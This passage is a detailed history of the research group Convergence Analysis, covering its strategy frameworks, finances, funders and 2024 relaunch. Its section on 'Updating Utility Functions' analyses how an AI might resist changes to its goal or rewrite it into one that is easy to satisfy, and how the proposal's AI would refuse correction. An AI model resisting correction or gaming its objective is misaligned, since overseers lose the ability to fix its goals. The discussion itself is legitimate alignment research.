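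The order matters because each quality can do harm if the ones before it are missing. More benevolence is very rarely harmful. More intelligence is dangerous in someone with bad enough values. For example, it would be a mistake to teach terrorists about biotechnology. More power is dangerous in people with bad values and in well-meaning people with bad plans.

A policymaker might want to benefit all countries and generations but believe this requires the fastest possible technological progress. If that belief is wrong, helping the policymaker into higher office makes things worse, because it gives the mistaken plan more force. Better information about the risks of new technology might change the plan. In the state-space model, power mostly adds speed, while intelligence can also change direction. The same information could do harm if it went to a nationalistic policymaker, who might use it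 to seek an advantage over other countries.

Intelligence and power therefore each have a threshold below which increasing them does harm. MichaelA and Shovelain did not know where the thresholds were and expected them to vary. For example, it might be safe to teach a purely selfish government about global priorities but not about biotechnology. Above the threshold, the qualities reinforce each other, so making a senior civil servant altruistic is worth more than making someone with little influence altruistic. The ranking assumes that all three qualities are equally easy to improve. When a reader asked which was easiest, Aird answered that it would depend on the kind of benevolence, intelligence or power, and that people should consider this separately.

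Carl Shulman raised the strongest objection, that the framework treats power as an all-purpose resource for good or ill, when some kinds of power only work well for particular ends. For example, strict rules for reproducing experiments give prestige to scientists who find real effects, and make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote pseudoscience. GiveWell has influence over donors, but could not send most of them to charities that had failed good trials. Shulman thought altruists should give special weight to tools that favour the truth, like science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert added that this meant building institutions that help anyone to do good, instead of picking out good people and giving them power.

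Aird agreed and edited the post. He argued that the definitions already allowed for the point, because a tool that is more useful for good plans gives more power to people with good plans. But he admitted that the post had barely mentioned this, and that looking at the tool may often be better than looking at the person who receives it. Kristoffersson added the subject to Convergence's list of topics to expand on. Shulman's approach has a practical advantage, since checking whether a rule rewards accurate results is easier than judging a stranger's benevolence.

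A later set of criteria for judging future global governance institutions started from the framework's three qualities and added others, including stability and scope. MichaelA and Shovelain had already reused the vector field, this time with arrows to show which changes in an actor would be beneficial.

### Information hazards and other downside risks

A downside risk is a chance that a well-meant action will do harm. Convergence had been concerned about such risks since its 2019 article warning about information hazards, and later wrote a post on "memetic downside risks", which come from the way ideas spread and change. Aird brought up that post when a reader, Halffull, suggested the benevolence framework covered only half of the problem. Before sharing an idea, Halffull wanted to know how easily a malevolent person could use it, how likely it was to reach one, and whether the first people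 to hear it would keep it to themselves.

Aird thought the framework could handle these questions. If an idea makes whoever hears it more capable, it should go to benevolent people, and an idea that spreads easily is riskier because nobody can control who gets it. People who would pass on a harmful idea must lack either good values or the foresight to see the harm, which is a reason not to give them more power. But for actions that work mainly by spreading ideas, he said he might rely more on the concepts of information hazards and memetic downside risks than on the framework.

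### Updating Utility Functions

LessWrong's page for the group, *Convergence Analysis (org)*, lists no posts between the vector-field article of January 2020 and *Goodhart's Law Causal Diagrams* in April 2022. The page also omits the 2019 article on strategy research, so the gap is weak evidence of a pause. The next post listed, from May 2022, is a technical proposal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

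In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain started from the fact that nobody can write down exactly what humans value. An AI that pursued a rough version with enough skill could cause a catastrophe, so it would be better if the AI improved its understanding of its goal over time. It is difficult to give it an incentive to do so. If the AI judges plans by its current utility function, it will resist any change to that function. If it judges them by whatever function it would have afterwards, it can score well by giving itself one that is very easy to satisfy.

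Their solution was to define the goal indirectly. A process produces a series of utility functions, each closer to some final one, as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 get closer to 1. The AI's goal is the final function, or limit, from the beginning. Its beliefs about the limit can change while the goal stays the same. The AI therefore has a reason to learn more about the limit, to keep its options open until it is confident, and to refuse a different goal.

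In Skalse and Shovelain's example, a group of computer-simulated human brains spends many years discussing what humans want, then passes its best guess and some notes to the next group, which does the same. Nobody would have to run these simulations, because they only define the answer, and the AI could estimate it by any method.

Skalse and Shovelain called this a possible partial solution and listed several problems. The AI would have to be quite intelligent for the method to work, which ruled out the systems of the time. All the information needed to work out human values would also have to be in the process from the start. If the process could bring in more later, for instance through a survey, the AI might influence the results. Somebody would still have to design a process that definitely reaches a limit, and make sure that limit is the right one.

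A commenter who broadly liked the post argued that this last problem was the main one, and that the proposal had "hidden away" the hardest part inside the process. Skalse and Shovelain had considered the problem less important than the method's complexity and computing requirements, because other ways of giving an advanced AI a utility function have similar problems. The commenter replied that none of those other ways is known to work either, so the proposal was a new and potentially productive framing of the problem rather than a solution. The commenter was right about this. Choosing the process is also especially risky, because an AI built this way would resist being given a different goal, even if its designers realised they had chosen the wrong process. No later use of the proposal is known.

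## Staff, money and the change into an institute, 2018 to 2026

Convergence published its research with almost no paid staff. Rozendal was a temporary research assistant, and Aird was a researcher and writer. Sara Haxhia and Skalse also contributed, but the terms of their involvement are unknown.

It is also unclear who paid Rozendal and Aird, if anybody did. Convergence reported no expenses for 2019, so it does not seem to have paid Rozendal that year. In 2020 it spent $15,186 in total, which is the most it could have paid Aird. A founder or an outside donor may have paid either of them directly.

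Convergence reported no employees on its tax return for 2022, most of which appears on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings. It listed three officers who each worked 40 hours a week without pay: Shovelain as president of the board, Kristoffersson as chief executive, and Harry Day as secretary and treasurer. The other two board members, Kristian Ronn and Andrew Stewart, each worked an hour a week, also unpaid.

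Convergence may have had someone on its payroll in 2021. It spent $59,756 that year and listed $49,422 of that as "other expenses". It made no grants, so the remaining $10,334 went on either pay or professional fundraisers.

### Six years of tax returns

Siviq's page for 2019, *Convergence Analysis*, also has the main figures from the later returns:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at the end of the year |
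|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 2020 | $173,645 | $15,186 | $158,959 |
| 2021 | $809,396 | $59,756 | $908,599 |
| 2022 | $251,000 | $136,198 | $1,023,401 |
| 2023 | $336,147 | $667,844 | $691,704 |
| 2024 | $964,890 | $978,010 | $678,584 |

Convergence received $500 in 2019, the year it urged donors to fund new strategy organisations. By the end of 2022 it had received about $1.23 million and spent $211,140, roughly a sixth of it, so lack of money alone does not explain its limited hiring from 2021 onwards.

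Donors had restricted $458,343 of the balance at the end of 2022 to particular purposes, which left the group $565,058 to spend freely. It is not known why the group saved so much while its officers worked unpaid. It may have been saving to hire a team, since it spent almost five times as much in 2023 as in 2022, and its unrestricted savings fell to $102,451.

### What the money paid for

The largest expense in 2022 was $87,693 for research contractors. Two thirds of this went to a project on modelling cooperation between groups that develop advanced AI, and a fifth went to research on pandemic defence. Only 13% went to existential-risk strategy, the subject the founders had started the group to study. The balance shifted quickly over the next two years, according to the returns for 2023 and 2024, which Siviq also reproduces:

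| Research spending | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling AI cooperation | $58,145 | $113,591 | $28,628 |
| Pandemic defence | $17,840 | $86,446 | $26,630 |
| Existential-risk strategy | $11,708 | $284,517 | $701,434 |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 13% | 59% | 93% |

The 2022 figure understates how much strategy work the group did, because a tax return does not count unpaid hours as an expense. Three officers working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks would work a total of 5,760 hours. The return does not divide these hours by project, so it is unclear how much of their time the founders spent on strategy.

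Convergence also spent $46,731 on management fees in 2022 and did not name the recipients. It reported zero pay for each of its officers, who are the obvious candidates, and ticked a box to confirm that it had paid no current officer or director. It also answered no when asked whether any unrelated organisation or person had paid them for their work for Convergence. Management fees rose to $114,384 in 2023. That year the group again entered zero beside every name but left the box blank. This could be a slip, and it ticked the box again in 2024.

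The returns would not show whether a founder lived on savings, had another job or received a personal grant for independent research. They also do not cover the first two years of the collaboration. Nonprofits only have to name contractors they pay more than $100,000 in a year. Convergence paid no contractor that much in 2022, 2023 or 2024, so its researchers' names are missing.

The descriptions of the work are less reliable than the figures. Convergence reported for 2022 that the cooperation project had revised its model of AI competition and added a tool for running Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a model many times with random variations. The project had also drafted a paper on windfall clauses, under which an AI company promises to share extremely large profits. Convergence used the same description in 2023 and almost the same one in 2024, so at least some of this work must be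 listed under the wrong year.

### Hosted projects

Convergence acted as fiscal sponsor for outside projects on pandemic defence and modelling cooperation. This arrangement lets a research team accept charitable donations without setting up its own nonprofit. Convergence's *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains the steps. The team signs an agreement with an established nonprofit, which receives and holds the team's money. The nonprofit provides contracts, lets the team pay its salaries and expenses, files the tax returns, and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

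A sponsor's accounts can make it look much bigger than it is. When a donor gives $83,000 to a hosted project, the sponsor's revenue rises by $83,000, but the sponsor can't use the money for its own research.

The best evidence that Convergence hosted both the modelling cooperation and pandemic defence projects is in its 2024 return on Siviq. It reported $55,258 in "sponsee fees" that year, exactly what it spent on the two projects combined.

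### The funders

Most of the grants that can be traced came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to work on existential risk. He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises applications and recommends grants to donors. Its public list has one column for the organisation or project that a grant is meant to support and another for the charity that receives the money. This makes it possible to separate Convergence's own grants from the ones it received for others:

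| Year of the funding round | For Convergence's own work | For other projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | Modeling Cooperation, $50,000 |
| 2020 | General support, $10,000 | Modeling Cooperation, $74,000 |
| 2021 | Project AI Clarity, $103,000; general support, $13,000 | Modeling Cooperation, $83,000; Research on AI & International Relations, $34,000 |
| 2022 | None | Consequence Foundries, $168,000; Modeling Cooperation, $83,000 |
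| 2023 | None | Technologies for Pandemic Defense, $86,000 |
| 2024 | AI Clarity, $67,000 | None |

Other projects accounted for $578,000 (82%) of the $704,000 recommended up to 2023. Little is known about two of them, Consequence Foundries and Research on AI & International Relations, and the 2022 return lists neither name among the programmes. Consequence Foundries may have been an earlier name for the pandemic project, which was already spending money in 2022, a year before the first grant under its own name.

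These are recommendations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) warns that some grants might never go ahead. Other organisations' tax returns, collected on the grant database Grantable's page *Convergence Analysis*, suggest that these ones did. The page lists yearly payments from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away: $84,000 in 2020, $233,000 in 2021, $251,000 in 2022 and $86,000 in 2023. Each matches the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended to Tallinn for that year, and Founders Pledge described the grants' purposes in similar terms. It was almost certainly passing on Tallinn's money, so counting the two as separate funders would count the same grants twice.

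The 2022 payment from Founders Pledge also equalled Convergence's entire revenue for the year. All of it was for Consequence Foundries and Modeling Cooperation, so Convergence received nothing for its own research.

Three funders probably account for almost all of Convergence's 2020 revenue. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, gave $39,282 for general support. With the $84,000 from Founders Pledge and the $50,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended at the end of 2019, the total is $173,282, which is $363 less than the revenue Convergence reported. This assumes that the $50,000 arrived in 2020, which is likely because the group reported only $500 for 2019. The $50,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own account. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had provided the fund's first $2 million or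 so, using donations from Tallinn.

Founders Pledge provided $233,000 of Convergence's 2021 revenue, but the source of the remaining $576,396 is unknown. Convergence filed two Forms 8282 in 2022, which charities use to report that they have disposed of donated property, so some of this revenue may have been donated as property. The unknown donors probably paid for much of the later expansion. Convergence had $612,434 in unrestricted savings at the end of 2021, far more than the known grants for general support could account for, and it spent most of this in 2023.

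The sources of another $250,000 in 2023 and $520,774 in 2024 are unknown. The known funders in 2024 were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($320,000), the Foresight Institute ($77,116) and Founders Pledge ($47,000). The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosts accounts for other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its $320,000 may have come from one of them. Across all six years, known grants make up slightly less than half of the group's revenue.

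### A small group among larger ones

One commenter on LessWrong thought that Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson seemed to be outside the private discussions at larger organisations. If this was true, it was a serious handicap, because much strategy work stayed private and the three could have been repeating it or missing objections to it. The group did have contacts elsewhere in the field. Shovelain had worked with several of its organisations, and both founders had been at the first AI Safety Camp. Convergence was also involved in a strategy unconference, a meeting where the participants set the programme, at the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on effective altruist projects, and it advised Lionheart Ventures, a venture capital firm.

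It remains unclear whether the commenter was right, since people can know a field well and still miss its private conversations. Convergence also reported on its tax returns that it advised organisations "on the forefront of AI technologies" about safe and ethical decisions. It repeated this claim in almost the same words for three years, without naming the organisations or describing the advice.

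Convergence was small. In the first funding round of 2021, Tallinn gave it $13,000 for general support, his second-smallest grant in the round, and another $103,000 for its Project AI Clarity. His other grants included $478,000 for a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute, $221,000 for the research group AI Impacts and $145,000 for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the second round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), Convergence was the receiving charity for two other projects but got nothing for itself.

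The size of a grant is only a rough guide to what people in the field thought of the group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several assessors to estimate how valuable each grant would be, and the donors decide how much weight to give each assessor. The system favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about, so a project can receive a large grant even if the other assessors consider it mediocre. Grant size also reflects the size of the organisation, since larger organisations need more money.

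### From collaboration to institute

In March 2024 Convergence relaunched as an AI governance institute with a team of ten. It said it had built up the team from 2021 to 2023, but its tax returns suggest that most of the growth in its paid team came at the end of that period. Spending on contractors for existential-risk strategy was $11,708 in 2022 and rose more than twentyfold in 2023. Advertising spending also rose, from nothing in 2022 to $31,717 in 2023, possibly because the group was recruiting.

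Convergence began moving towards AI before the relaunch. It already had a project called AI Clarity in the first half of 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for it again in 2024. Convergence's earlier work had also included AI, but as one existential risk among several.

After the relaunch, the group still legally had no employees. It reported $661,173 in "team fees" for 2024, which must have gone to at least seven contractors, since none received more than $100,000. About two thirds of the research spending was outside the United States, across twelve countries and territories, and half of that was in the United Kingdom.

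Shovelain and Kristoffersson remained officers, each working 40 hours a week and again with no reported pay, though the group now spent nearly $1 million a year. The 2024 return lists Shovelain as "President & CEO" and Kristoffersson as "CEO". It also misspells Shovelain's name, so listing two chief executives may be another mistake. Michael Keough had replaced Day as secretary and treasurer.

Convergence still called its main programme "existential risk strategy research" on its 2024 return. The label is weak evidence that the work had stayed the same, because the group had hardly changed its description of the programme since 2022. It had also kept its original mission statement, which mentions research into the future of civilisation and risks to it, but not AI.

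Hosted projects made up only 7% of research spending in 2024, but Convergence kept sponsoring them and now advertises the service to people working on AI safety and governance. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $40,000 for Modeling Cooperation, plus up to $26,000 if the project raised money elsewhere. In 2026 it recommended $35,000 for Convergence itself and $108,000 for Modeling Cooperation, nearly all of it from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
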